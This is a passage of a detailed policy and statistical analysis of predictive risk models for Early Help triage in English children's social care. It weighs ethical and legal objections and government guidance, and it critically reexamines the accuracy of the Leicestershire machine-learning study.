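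Kathy Evans, chief executive of the charity Children England, had read Hackney council's privacy assessment for its tool. She told Professional Social Work (*Plan to trial 'big data' analytics in social care sparks ethics debate*, 2019) she was alarmed that the council would neither inform the people whose data it used nor let them opt out. Keddell and Stanley asked how a family support worker was supposed to explain that a knock on the door "resulted from today's routine computations".

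Parents seem to share the concern. *Red flags!* reports a survey of 843 parents, designed to represent parents across the UK. Only 14% thought it acceptable for agencies to link administrative records without consent, and 81% thought governments should publicise the practice. The question was about linking records in general, so some parents might feel differently about linking that led to an offer of help. In interviews for the same study, some parents described avoiding services.

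Sue White, a professor of social work at Sheffield, told the same magazine she doubted that scoring individual families met the legal test for sharing data without consent. According to Munro, the test in England is concern that a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, and Early Help is for families below that threshold. The law may be less strict, since the Department for Education's guide allows some sharing even after a family has refused support.

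Councils have offered anonymity as a safeguard. Hackney sent its data to Xantura without names, and the company sent back a list with levels of priority. This limits what the company learns about a family, but the council still has to match each entry to a household to use the list. Munro quotes the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who concluded that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous "but never both".

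A more convincing answer is to tell people. At triage this is fairly easy. When the school asks Dawn whether it may refer her, it can add that a computer will score the family's records and that a person will make the decision. Telling people is harder when a council searches the whole population, because it would have to write to every parent and respect any refusals. Some of the families it most wanted to find would presumably opt out. That is a serious drawback for the council, but critics would say it shows why the council should not search secretly.

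These objections apply however accurate the model is. If anything, trying to improve its accuracy makes the problem worse, because developers will be tempted to ask for police, health or benefits records as well.

### Money for software and money for families

Hackney council argued that shrinking budgets meant it could help fewer families, so it needed a tool to find the right ones early. Keddell and Stanley reply that this accepts the cuts as given and treats a shortage of services as a problem of matching families to services, while the software takes more money out of the budget.

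Hackney paid Xantura about £360,000, according to Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*. At £4,000 a family, again an invented figure, that would buy Early Help for 90 families. Liddicott answered that a year in care cost around £50,000 per child, so the council did not need to prevent many cases to save money. On his figure, the contract would pay for itself after about seven years of avoided care in total, for one child or several. But nobody has shown that the flags kept any child out of care. Community Care later reported that Hackney had dropped the tool and that a grant had paid for the pilot, so the council may not have been free to spend the money on family support instead.

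Munro judges prediction by the standards of medical screening, where it is wrong to look for a condition without an effective treatment and enough capacity to provide it. A better model would meet the requirement for an accurate test, but not these two. It might help a council choose who gets its scarce places, but it would not create more. Steve Walker, then director of children's services in Leeds, said most directors could already name the areas of greatest need without an algorithm and should concentrate on better practice.

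Evidence could weaken the cost argument more than the others. That argument would be much weaker if a council had spare Early Help places and a trial showed that flagging families led to better outcomes than spending the same money on staff.

### How far the critics go

Few people who make these arguments want a permanent ban. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) has not called for one. Its *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) covers only tools that produce text, sound or images, not tools that score families. It asks employers to assess the tools' effects on equality and data protection, and warns social workers that they remain accountable for whatever they do with a tool's output.

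Ross, writing as BASW's chair in *AI, Social Work, and Our Shared Future*, sets out BASW's general position that AI must support human rights, dignity and equality. She also raises Kerr's question of whether people should have a legal right to a human decision. Luke Geoghegan, BASW's head of policy, told Community Care, in *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, that some members were anxious about AI and others thought it a silver bullet. He was undecided.

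The association made its sharpest comment on prediction itself in 2019, when a government-backed research centre announced trials of predictive models. Maris Stratulis, national director of BASW England, criticised the role of profit-making companies and called for a focus on "good relationship based social work practice" instead. Social Work England, which regulates the profession, is more welcoming to technology in general. In *Innovation, AI and social work practice*, Blackmore (2026), one of its executive directors, finds it unsurprising that social workers are embracing AI to free up time for the people they support. That reason for using AI applies more to note-taking software than to models that flag families.

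Bath (2026), a family law barrister, warned in July in *Predictive AI in children's social care* that predictive tools could do "significant and often irreversible damage", particularly to marginalised groups. She is asking for a pause, and for legislators to bring in stronger legal and procedural safeguards and better evaluation. A notice with the same title from her chambers, 4PB (2026), adds that she also sees the tools as a potential force for good. Carey and Singh, in *The problem of AI use in social work with children and families*, are equally worried about the surveillance of poor and minority families, but conclude that the main challenge is how to govern AI, not whether to use it.

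Munro went further in 2019, concluding that the new problems seemed to outweigh the potential benefits "at present". She also suggested that governments consider a sunset clause, under which a system would be evaluated after perhaps three years and could be abolished if the results were disappointing.

*Bad decisions*, from the campaign site Rights for Children, rejects the tools outright. It argues that machine learning has totally failed to predict risk in families, which a good enough model would disprove. Its other arguments, which no test result could settle, are that social work should not aim to predict risk or flag families by their characteristics, and that universal support is better than policing.

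Redden, Dencik and Warne (2020) examined three English systems in *Datafied child welfare services* and concluded that nobody should treat them as neutral aids to decisions. Redden proposes that councils consult the public before introducing such a tool, with particular effort to involve the families most likely to be scored. This would go further than a list of safeguards because the public could rule out some uses altogether, which she calls "no-go" areas.

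## The case for use only under set conditions

A third group would let a council use a model once the council has passed certain tests. Most official advice in England takes this view. The protection this offers depends on what the tests are, whether a council can pass them, and whether anyone would stop a council that failed.

### Whether to use a model at all

Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) set out this position at length in *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science, and at Oxford's Rees Centre, which studies children's social care and education. The research centre What Works for Children's Social Care commissioned them to ask whether machine learning in this field is ethical and, if so, "how and under what circumstances". They reviewed the literature, compared ethical codes for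 social work with those for AI, and held a discussion with 31 people and a workshop with ten family members who had been through the social care system. They called their results preliminary.

The researchers asked whether councils should use machine learning to flag children and young people for Early Help at all before they asked how to do it well. They named three circumstances that might rule out even a well-built model: cuts to public services, organisations and staff who are not ready, and social inequality that keeps families in poverty. Hackney council justified its tool by pointing to its shrinking budget, but on the researchers' view that is a reason for doubt.

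The conditions themselves are less precise. The researchers combined the two sets of codes into values (respect each person's dignity, connect with people openly, care for everyone's wellbeing, protect social justice), principles for fair, supportive and accountable care, and a list of professional virtues. A council seems unlikely to conclude that it has failed to respect dignity. These values are a good way to start a debate about a tool, but they do not set a threshold below which the council must abandon it.

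In the more concrete of the review's eight recommendations, Leslie and colleagues wanted national government to make responsible design and use compulsory. They wanted councils to obtain consent and involve a wide range of people when they design, buy and introduce models. They also proposed using data to study why families come to need social care, and building models around families' strengths and possible good outcomes as well as risk. The others cover shared learning between councils, research on readiness, and better data and training.

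### What the 2024 guidance asks of a council

The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) takes councils through ten stages, from choosing a problem to retiring the tool, but they have no legal duty to follow it. The department asked a government team that works on trustworthy uses of data and AI to write the guidance, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's blog post *Guidance for local authorities on data analytics in children's social care* (2024).

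The department treats prediction as the last step, which a council should attempt only after showing that it can confidently use simpler analysis of what has happened and why. The council should also score highly on every part of a self-assessment of its data and skills. It needs experienced data scientists, support from the people the tool would affect, explicit backing from its leaders and an outside group able to challenge the work. The department regards predictions about individual children as especially risky, and warns that recent studies have failed to show that machine learning can identify which individual children are at risk.

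The department still doesn't rule such predictions out. One of its examples is a forecast of how many care placements a council will need, which doesn't score individuals. Another is a tool that identifies individual children who are unlikely to be ready for school at five, so that scarce support reaches the families who need it most. That is very close to a flag for Early Help. The department advises against tools that leave staff little room to reach their own conclusions, such as one that automatically refers every child with a high score for assessment.

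The Department for Education advises that a council with poor records and no means of improving them should not build a tool. A companion document, *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers*, lists four things to check: whether the records represent the population, and whether they are relevant, recent and accurate. The department also wants councils to update a tool whenever policy or practice changes, and suggests giving a model a "sell by date".

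The department accepts critics' argument that a model can go wrong because poorer families are over-represented in the records. Its remedy is to collect data on more children, including those with no contact with social care, but that means putting many more families under the kind of monitoring that critics object to. In its main guidance, the department also tells councils to use no more data than necessary. It acknowledges the trade-off between reducing bias and limiting data collection, and leaves each council to settle it.

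In alpha testing, analysts run the model on past records and measure its precision, recall and accuracy for different demographic groups against minimum figures that the council chose at the design stage. In beta testing, the model scores new cases as they arrive, for instance alongside the normal process, without yet affecting the public. The council should go ahead only if there is clear evidence that the tool is accurate and will probably improve outcomes for families and work better than what staff already do.

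Choosing the minimum performance figures before building the model is sensible, because it stops a council from deciding afterwards that whatever the model achieved was good enough. But the department suggests no figures, saying that the right level depends on the decision, since missing a child who needs protection is worse than missing a child in need. A council that set its minimum recall at 50% could pass its own test while missing half the children it was meant to identify.

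The two parts of the testing also cannot deliver everything the department wants. While nobody acts on the scores, a council can learn how often the model agrees with its staff, but not whether families are better off. To find that out, it has to show the scores to workers who are deciding about real families. The department suggests such a trial, for a limited period, to judge whether decisions improve, but by then the tool is already affecting the public.

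The department recommends a data protection impact assessment and, for riskier projects, assessments of the impact on equality and children's rights. Councils should also set up an oversight group that includes practitioners, lawyers and people the tool affects, with independent members if the risk is high. Experts should be able to inspect the code, and staff and families should be able to challenge a result. The department also asks whether a council has the capacity to help the extra families a tool might find, one of the requirements Munro borrowed from medical screening.

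Families are supposed to take part throughout. The Department for Education's *Develop and use data analytics tools in children's social care* lists engaging with practitioners and families as the first task. Yet for the school-readiness tool, the department tells councils to consult heads of early intervention, special needs coordinators, safeguarding leads in primary schools and the council's group for children in care, but does not list parents of the four-year-olds the tool would score.

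A few of the department's design ideas would address some objections to flags. To avoid stigmatising a family, a council could show staff the facts that produced a high score but hide the score. It could also hide names until a child passes the cut-off. The department's case study goes further and describes a tool with no score. Social Finance worked with Leeds and Stockport councils on this tool, Family Context, which brings together information about a family that practitioners had spent hours looking for. Practitioners asked for simple pages showing when each service last had contact with the family, how old the information was, how far back the search went and which areas it covered. This is close to the shared screen that Redden proposed.

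### The November 2026 guidance

Ministers have recently backed other kinds of AI. On 20 November 2026 the government published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education wrote jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. It is also non-statutory. It is mainly for councils and covers both children's and adults' services. The departments describe it as a foundation they expect to add to.

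The departments announced the guidance in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), where they promise principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. They promote using AI to transcribe and summarise case notes, translate, search long case histories and identify gaps in support. Identifying gaps might come close to a triage flag, since a program that searches a file for help a family never got would be doing part of the same job. The departments give no example of this use, and they don't mention risk scores or prediction in the announcement. Their main evidence comes from adult social care in Swindon, where a pilot of an AI tool cut administrative time by 63%.

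Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, welcomed the guidance for "keeping practitioners and their professional judgement central". Almost everyone in this debate would agree with that principle, but it becomes a condition only when somebody specifies what it requires, such as that workers can read the whole form, can overrule the score without writing a justification, and have enough time for both.

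### What the law requires

The law, unlike the guidance, binds councils. UK data protection law requires them to have a lawful basis for using personal records, and consent is only one of several. The Department for Education advises that staff need not seek consent to share information for "safeguarding and promoting the welfare of children", because they can rely on a legal obligation or a public task instead. Early Help plausibly falls within promoting welfare. Sue White and Munro took a stricter view of the law. Part of the disagreement arises because a lawful basis is not always enough. What a parent tells a GP or social worker is also confidential, and records about health need a further justification.

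"Public task" also covers only what is necessary for the task. If a list of pupils who miss more than half of school would find the same children, or a shared screen would give triage staff what they need, a council would struggle to show that it needs a model. So whether a council can rely on "public task" depends partly on how much better the model does than simpler methods.

Leslie and colleagues recommended that councils make consent part of how they build and use models, but the department tells councils they can generally do without it. A council can therefore comply with the law and still not follow the ethics review's recommendations.

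The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions. The rules apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no person was meaningfully involved in making it. To judge whether a person was meaningfully involved, the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. If the rules apply, the organisation must tell the person affected about the decision, let them comment on it or contest it, and have a human review it if they ask. The Act is stricter if the decision uses sensitive information, such as health records.

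A flag shown next to a school's form should fall outside these rules as long as the triage worker really decides. Many councils would presumably promise this. Stockport Council's public notice, *AI and automated tools*, commits the council to having an authorised officer check the information and make the final decision. Low scores are a harder case. If a busy front door stopped reading forms that scored below 0.1, a program would in effect have decided that Dawn's family gets no help, even though nobody had refused her anything. The department's warning concerns children whom a tool refers automatically, but the same reasoning ought to cover children whom it screens out.

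Under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, councils must have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity and fostering good relations between groups. The Local Government Association, the councils' membership body, explains in *Responsibly buying AI* that this means knowing how a policy might affect equality and using that knowledge in the decision. A council keeps the duty when it hires a company to process its data, so it cannot shift responsibility to the supplier if the tool turns out to be worse for disabled children. The critics' main worry about bias is that a model mistakes being poor for being dangerous. The duty does not cover poverty, so it addresses this worry only where poverty overlaps with race, disability or another protected characteristic.

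Finally, the government wants more sharing of records. In the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, introduced in December 2024, ministers proposed a duty on agencies to share information relevant to a child's welfare unless doing so would harm the child more than it helped. They also proposed a single identifier for each child, and chose to pilot the NHS number. An identifier would help any model, because the department's list of data problems includes records that wrongly combine two children and records of the same child that have not been linked. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a national survey, also covers inconsistent collection of identifiers. It is less clear that the duty would help, because it concerns information that somebody judges relevant to a particular child, and copying every pupil's attendance into a model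 each month is quite different. The department's planned statutory guidance on the duty would be the natural place to settle this.

### Dawn's council applies for its own permission

Suppose Dawn's council wants to show a flag beside each form at its front door. In this invented example, it receives 5,000 referrals a year, sends 20% of them to Early Help, and has three years of records. Its analysts set aside a fifth of the 15,000 records for testing. Of these 3,000 children, 600 went to Early Help. The model flags 450 of the 600, so its recall is 75%. With that many cases, the 95% margin of error is only about 3.5 percentage points either way.

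The analysts then check a minority ethnic group that makes up 2% of referrals. The test data contain 60 of these children, and 12 went to Early Help. If the model flags nine of those 12, recall is again 75%, and the council might report that the model treats the group equally. But with only 12 children, the true recall could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%. The analysts can narrow this range by rotating which fifth of the records they hold back, so that they test on every record once. They would then have 60 children from the group who went to Early Help, and a range of roughly 62% to 85%, so a model that missed far more children in this group than in others could still pass this check.

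The usual way to get more children in each group is to pool records with neighbouring councils, and Leslie and colleagues wanted councils' data scientists to work together. But pooling would mix the records of councils that disagree about who needs Early Help.

The date of the records is an even bigger problem, because the move to Family Help will change triage decisions by the end of March 2027, and the department's rule is to update a tool when practice changes. To get three years of decisions made under the new system, the council will have to wait until 2030.

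The council's position today would look something like this:

| Condition | Could it meet it today? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for using the records | Probably | Public task, if simpler methods would not do |
| A person makes each decision | Yes | Only if staff still read forms with low scores |
| Families know and agree | In part | The school can ask Dawn, but nobody asked the families in the old records |
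| Assessments of data protection and equality | Yes | The council can write these itself |
| Minimum precision and recall overall | Yes | It chooses the figures |
| Similar accuracy across groups | Only for larger groups | Too few children in small ones |
| Records that match current practice | No | Family Help changes what triage staff decide |
| Experts can inspect the model | If it builds its own | A supplier may refuse |
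| Evidence that triage or outcomes improve | No | Needs a trial with real decisions |
| Enough places for the families it finds | Uncertain | Depends on new funding |

The conditions the council can meet today are mostly ones it controls or writes itself, and those it can't meet concern whether the model works. Someone who takes the conditions seriously would therefore tell Dawn's council to wait, and perhaps to build something like Family Context in the meantime. In practice this is close to the pause Bath has asked for, although a supporter of conditions would allow a trial once the new records exist.

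### Whether anyone enforces the conditions

Critics reply that conditions are easy to write but seldom enforced, and there is considerable evidence for this. Leslie and colleagues asked for a national mandate in 2020, but the government has since issued only two sets of advice, which councils are free to ignore. This spring the Department for Education was still gathering evidence on AI in children's social care, with a response due in the summer. The department can check whether a tool passed its tests only if it knows which councils have one. Burke and colleagues found that most studies of such models reported little about errors or bias, so outsiders often could not check either.

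Social workers differ widely on who is responsible for overseeing AI tools, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute study reported by the news site LocalGov (Eichler, 2026). The institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils and also found no consensus on appropriate use in statutory work. Its researchers warned that social workers could end up carrying too much of the risk for errors. The interviews concerned AI-generated content, not scores, but a triage worker who is supposed to be the human safeguard would be in a similar position. The institute wants the government to require councils to report on their use of AI.

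Councils are also badly placed to hold a supplier to account. The Department for Education accepts that there is little evaluation of third-party tools, that councils without technical staff will find them hard to scrutinise, and that commercial sensitivities may keep a supplier from explaining its model. Research in Practice's *Developing ethical AI for social work* advises demanding evidence of reliability and error rates before buying. That could work well if many councils did it, because suppliers would then have to produce the figures to win contracts, but one council asking alone has much less leverage.

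The legal duties can be enforced. The data protection regulator can order a council to stop using records unlawfully, and a court can overturn a decision taken without due regard to equality. But families cannot complain about a tool unless they know it exists, and the duties mostly govern how a council reaches its decision, so a council can have due regard to equality and still buy an inaccurate model. The enforceable conditions therefore have little to do with accuracy, and no one outside the council has a duty to check whether the conditions on accuracy are met.

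That is a reason to make the conditions binding rather than drop them. A council could publish its minimum figures before the test and give its outside group the power to stop the project. The department could require both, along with a public register of the tools in use. Critics such as Keddell and Stanley would still object to scoring families in secret, but they could at least see which councils were doing it and how often the scores were wrong.

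## How accurately the Leicestershire models predicted triage decisions

Lima Neto and colleagues published the recall, precision and AUC of every method they tried in Leicestershire, along with their code, so outsiders can see how often the models' scores were wrong. Burke and colleagues found that few studies in this field do the same. The Leicestershire study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the *Journal of Computational Social Science* in 2024.

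The best Leicestershire model, the one for Early Help support, did somewhat better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the made-up model used earlier to explain these measures.

### The children and the decision

The council gave the researchers anonymised records of young people under 18 whom staff had assessed for Early Help between April 2019 and August 2022. After cleaning, 14,360 records remained. Staff had sent 33% of these children to Early Help support, the council's most intensive option. They had directed 57% to a group activity, a holiday scheme or an outside organisation, which counted as "some action", and had taken no action on the other 10%.

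The most serious cases have usually gone elsewhere before staff make the triage decision. Leicestershire County Council explains on its *early help* page that social workers first check every referral to make sure the child is safe and does not need a social worker, then pass the family on. The models therefore had to distinguish between children whose difficulties were mostly moderate, which is harder than telling a child in danger from one with no problems.

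The council created the service in April 2019 by merging four others, including its children's centres and its youth offending service, so the earliest decisions came from staff who had only just started working together. A year later the pandemic closed schools to most pupils and disrupted the attendance figures. The researchers do not describe dividing the records by date, so they presumably tested the models on children from the same months as the children in the training data. That is an easier test than predicting next year's decisions.

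The researchers' label records what the council did, although they write of young people who "required" support. They describe the label both as the triage decision and as the service the young person received, which can differ because Leicestershire needs a family's consent. The label is also broad, since a twelve-week programme of family support and a keyworker who stays for a year both seem to count as Early Help support.

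If the fictional Sam had lived in Leicestershire, a place in its young carers' group would probably have counted as "some action", and regular visits from a family support worker as Early Help support. The choice between them would have depended on Sam's situation at home, and the models had almost no data about that.

### What the columns held

The table had 149 columns, nearly all about school. They covered absence, exclusions, changes of school, free school meals, special educational needs, home education and time in a pupil referral unit, which teaches children who have been excluded or cannot attend an ordinary school. Most facts appeared seven times, once for the previous term, once for the previous three terms and once for each of the five previous school years. The researchers also had each child's age and sex, a measure of income deprivation around the child's home, and a count of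 triage decisions.

The models did not use the referral form, so they lacked the reason somebody asked for help, which is the first thing a triage worker reads. They also lacked information about the parents' health, police involvement, debts and earlier contact with social workers.

About 5% of the values in the data were missing, and another 20% did not apply to the child, such as employment status for a six-year-old. The researchers dropped the 1,616 records (about a tenth of the total) that had more than 30% of their values missing, and filled the remaining blanks with zeros. Where a fact did not apply to a child, they marked this with a 1 in an additional column. This kind of recoding raised the number of columns to 363.

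Zero is a reasonable guess for a missing exclusion count, since most pupils have no exclusions, but a zero for attendance means that the child never came to school. The study's figures suggest that these zeros distorted the attendance data. Among children with a record, average attendance four years before the decision was 93%, but the researchers report averages of 61.5% for children who got "some action" and 56% for those who did not. Attendance for that year was blank or not applicable for 36% of the children. If all of them counted as zero, the overall average would be about 60%, which is consistent with the reported averages.

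On that reading, Leah, who is six and was a toddler four years ago, would have the same attendance figure as a persistent truant. Her companion column would let a model correct for this, but a child whose school had lost the record might have no such marker. The researchers tried several ways of estimating missing values, found none suitable, and considered it ethical not to fill them in, although replacing a blank with a zero also fills it in.

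### Thirteen methods, similar results

The researchers used 70% of the records (10,052) to build the models and kept the other 30% (4,308) for the final test. They used ten-fold cross-validation on the first set, which means they split it into ten portions, fitted the model on nine and checked it on the tenth, repeating this until each portion had been used for checking once. For the leading methods, they repeated the whole process 30 times with different random splits. The AUC varied by only about 0.01 between repeats, so chance differences in the splits do not explain the results.

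The Leicestershire study compared thirteen methods and a "dummy" rule that always predicts the more common answer. For Early Help support, gradient boosting did best, with an AUC of 0.633. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and adds them up, had an AUC of 0.622. The next best methods had similarly close scores, and several more complex ones did worse.

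When very different methods reach nearly the same accuracy, the records are more likely than the choice of method to be limiting it. Inconsistent triage decisions may also limit it. If two Leicestershire workers would often have disagreed about the same form, no model could have predicted the outcome well, however good its data. The study cannot separate these explanations, because it did not have two workers independently triage the same cases.

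For Early Help support, the team chose logistic regression and wrote that it had outperformed gradient boosting in the repeated checks. Its recall was higher, at 0.82 against 0.81, but gradient boosting was slightly ahead on AUC and precision. The two models performed practically equally, and there is a good argument for logistic regression because it is simpler and an analyst can read its weights directly.

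The researchers first tried a single model that chose among all three outcomes, but they judged its results unsatisfactory and built a separate yes-or-no model for each outcome. In slides for a talk in Paris in May 2024, Lima Neto and colleagues reported that the single model identified only 46% of the children who got Early Help support, against 83% for the separate model. Much of this difference in recall came from the threshold each model used to flag a child. The single model flagged far fewer children, so its precision was higher, 42% against 38%, and the recall figures alone make it look worse than it was.

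### Moving the cut-off

At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the logistic regression model for Early Help support had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.16, meaning it missed about five in six of the children whom staff had sent to support. Recall is often low when only a minority of children have the outcome and the records predict it only weakly, because few children then score above 0.5.

When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.25, recall rose to 0.82 and precision fell to 0.38. Both sets of figures come from cross-validation. For gradient boosting, lowering the cut-off to 0.27 raised recall from 0.11 to 0.81 and reduced precision from 0.53 to 0.38.

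The model itself did not improve when the cut-off moved. It gave every child the same score as before. The published figures do, however, show how the children divide between high, middling and low scores. For every 1,000 children, of whom 331 went to Early Help support, the numbers work out roughly like this:

| Score | Children | Sent to Early Help support | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 105 | 53 | 50% |
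| 0.25 to 0.5 | 616 | 220 | 36% |
| Below 0.25 | 279 | 58 | 21% |

The highest and lowest scores are somewhat informative. Staff sent half of the highest-scoring children to support, compared with a third of children overall. But more than 60% of children fall in the middle, where the share sent to support is close to the average. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 flagged this whole middle group, which produced nearly all the gain in recall. Picking 616 children at random would have found 204 of the 220.

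The researchers give two explanations for their choice of cut-off. The right one must be that they wanted the best balance between precision and recall, because the other, that they picked the value that maximises recall, would mean setting the cut-off at zero and flagging everybody. They also plot the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. At a cut-off of 0.25 the model's F1 score is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for flagging every child.

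### What the flags would have looked like

These are the results on the 4,308 records that the researchers had held back. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision | Precision if everyone is flagged | Share of children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Help support | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Some action | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 73% |
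| No action | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 55% |

The first model had almost the same recall and precision on new records as in cross-validation, so it had not simply memorised its training data.

The study gives rates rather than counts, but the counts can be estimated. If 33.1% of the test children went to Early Help support, as in the full set, that is about 1,426 children. At 83% recall, the model flagged about 1,184 of them. At 38% precision, it flagged about 3,115 children in total.

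| | Sent to Early Help support | Not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 1,184 | 1,931 | 3,115 |
| Model does not flag | 242 | 951 | 1,193 |
| Total | 1,426 | 2,882 | 4,308 |

The researchers' table of errors by group provides a check. It gives the number of boys and girls with the outcome and the share of each group that the model missed, which works out to 241 missed out of 1,423 children.

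The model would have flagged nearly three-quarters of the children, with about eight wrong flags for every five correct ones. It flagged 67% of the children whom staff had not sent to support.

If a council treated every referral as a possible case for intensive support, it would miss none of the 1,426 actual cases, and 33% of its flags would be correct. With the model, staff would have 1,193 fewer children to consider and 38% of the flags would be correct, but they would overlook 242 cases. Setting aside 1,193 forms at random would overlook about 395, roughly 150 more than the model.

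The model correctly leaves 951 children unflagged and wrongly leaves 242 unflagged, a ratio of about four to one. If missing a child is more than four times as bad as a wrong flag, a council would do better to flag everyone than to use the model at this cut-off. Many people who work in children's services would put the figure higher than four. A wrong flag here means only that a worker considers a family for support and decides against it, though a missed child may still get lighter help.

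The researchers marked a different cut-off on their curve as optimal. At that point, the model finds 53% of the children who went to support and wrongly flags 34% of the rest. On the test records, it would produce about 1,740 flags, 44% of them correct, and miss 670 children. A council with few places and little time might prefer this cut-off, but it would have to accept missing nearly half the children its own staff had sent to support.

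At the lower cut-off, this model is about 50% accurate, meaning it disagreed with the council's eventual decision about half the time. In nearly nine out of ten of those disagreements, it flagged a child for more help than the council gave. A rule that never flagged anybody would be 67% accurate, but that comparison is a little unfair because the researchers deliberately accepted more wrong flags in order to miss fewer children.

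### The other two models

The model for "some action" has the highest precision, at 61%, but staff took some action on 57% of the children, so flagging every child would be right 57% of the time. The dummy rule does this, and so misses nobody. In cross-validation, it has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.56, while gradient boosting has a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.60. The dummy rule has the higher F1 score, at 0.72 against 0.69.

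The researchers then adjusted this model to even out its errors across age groups and attendance levels. The adjusted model had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.59. They describe it as outperforming the original on recall, which it did by flagging about 82% of children instead of 73%. By their count, it classified about 58% of children correctly, one percentage point better than flagging every child.

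The model for "no action" is the weakest. It picked out around 2,350 of the 4,308 test children as needing nothing further. Staff had taken no action on about 275 of these and had found some form of help for the other 2,000 or more. Choosing 2,350 children at random would have turned up about 240 with no action, so the model did little better than random selection. The researchers say that none of the methods did well at this task.

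This result matters more than the other two to any council that hopes to save staff time, because a council can only do that safely with a model that recognises families who need no help. In Leicestershire's records, if the council had set aside the children this model flagged, it would have set aside about seven who got help for every one who did not.

Lima Neto and colleagues think that imbalance between the outcomes contributes to the low precision. They note that the "some action" model, which was trained on nearly equal numbers of children with and without the outcome, was the most precise. But precision rises with the base rate even when a model is no better at telling children apart. Precision for the three models was only five, four and one percentage points higher than it would be if every child were flagged. The AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, is lower for "some action"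 than for Early Help support. More balanced data would therefore have raised the precision figures without helping a triage worker much.

The preprint and the journal article both give the precision of the "some action" model as 0.61 in one place and 0.31 in another. The lower figure, which the researchers use when discussing the model's wrong flags, is a misprint that makes the model look far worse than it is. About 2,440 test children had this outcome, so a recall of 0.79 means about 1,930 correct flags. If only 31% of all flags were correct, the model would have flagged more than 6,200 children, but the test set had only 4,308. The study also gives this model's recall as 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 in different places. The table of errors by group supports 0.79.

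### Explaining why a child is flagged

The researchers used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to find out which facts mattered. For one child at a time, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the child's record, runs the model on each, and measures how the score changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, counting the copies closest to the real record most heavily. The weights in that sum show roughly which facts raised or lowered the child's score.

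Among children whom the model rightly flagged for Early Help support, the factors with the most weight were permanent exclusion; being out of education, employment or training; the ordinary move from primary to secondary school; referral for special educational needs; and attendance at a pupil referral unit. There are several reasons not to read these as warning signs, even though the list looks sensible.

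Some facts count towards opposite outcomes. Attendance at a pupil referral unit and being out of education or work are also among the most heavily weighted facts for children the third model correctly marked as needing no action. This can happen because each model compares one outcome with the other two combined, so a high weight cannot be taken as a sign of need.

The events are also too rare to account for most flags. In the study's table of averages, attendance at a pupil referral unit was around 1% in each period, and permanent exclusions were close to zero. The model flagged 72% of children, so nearly all the flags must have come from more common factors, probably in large part age. The median age was 8 among the children the model rightly flagged and 14 among those it rightly left unflagged. In the invented family, Leah would be more likely than Sam to be flagged, although Sam is the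 one who has stopped going to school.

Two of the findings do not fit the data. The researchers report that 91% of the children who required support attended a pupil referral unit and had a formal plan for special educational needs, compared with 77% of the others. Unit attendance was about 1%, so the 91% must describe something else, perhaps one of the recoded columns. The researchers also say the models relied on a column recording whether the young person was out of education, employment or training four years earlier. The study defines that status as applying only from the age of 16, but nobody in the data was older than 14 four years before the decision. Any weight on that column must therefore come from how the data were coded or from a mistake in the records.

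Another problem is that the researchers looked only at children whom the models had classified correctly. Among these, the flagged and unflagged children are bound to differ on whatever facts the model relies on, because the model used those facts to sort them. For the "some action" model, the correctly flagged children had a median age of 12 and the correctly unflagged ones a median of 6, but that gap reflects how the model sorted them. Across all the children, the age difference was much smaller, with an average of 9.3 for those who got some action and 8.5 for those who did not.

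The study's best-known finding, that fixed-term exclusions and free school meals may predict the need for Early Help, comes partly from comparing children the model correctly flagged with those it correctly left unflagged. For "some action", the flagged children had an average of 0.184 sessions of fixed-term exclusion and the unflagged children had 0.065. "Some action" is the lighter kind of help, so the exclusions result concerns holiday schemes and referrals to other organisations more than a family support worker. Free school meals were more common among children who did not get "some action". Most of those children went to Early Help support instead, so the free school meals part of the finding is more plausible.

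LIME could still help a triage worker check and follow up on a child's record. If it shows that a score is high mainly because of two exclusions last term, the worker can phone the school and ask whether the record is correct and what happened. It does not show why colleagues sent similar children to support, or whether the exclusions are related to the family's difficulties. When the model is a logistic regression, an analyst can read the exact weights without LIME, but they are hard to interpret because the 363 columns overlap. For example, seven versions of the same attendance figure will share the weight more or less arbitrarily.

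### What the researchers concluded

In the published study, the team is mostly cautious about the models. They call the Early Help support model's ability to tell children apart "moderate" and the "some action" model's "modest", and say that both produce a considerable number of wrong flags. They conclude that machine learning has the potential to support decisions in social care, but needs better methods for sparse and uncertain records and better ways of presenting results to staff. That is a fair reading of an AUC of 0.63, although the conclusion depends heavily on the word "potential".

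Lima Neto and colleagues are more confident in the 2024 slides, where they describe the predictive performance of the first two models as good and propose a two-step procedure for Leicestershire. The council would first run the Early Help support model and "proceed with" support for any child the model flagged. It would then run the "some action" model on the remaining children, and take no action on those whom neither model flagged.

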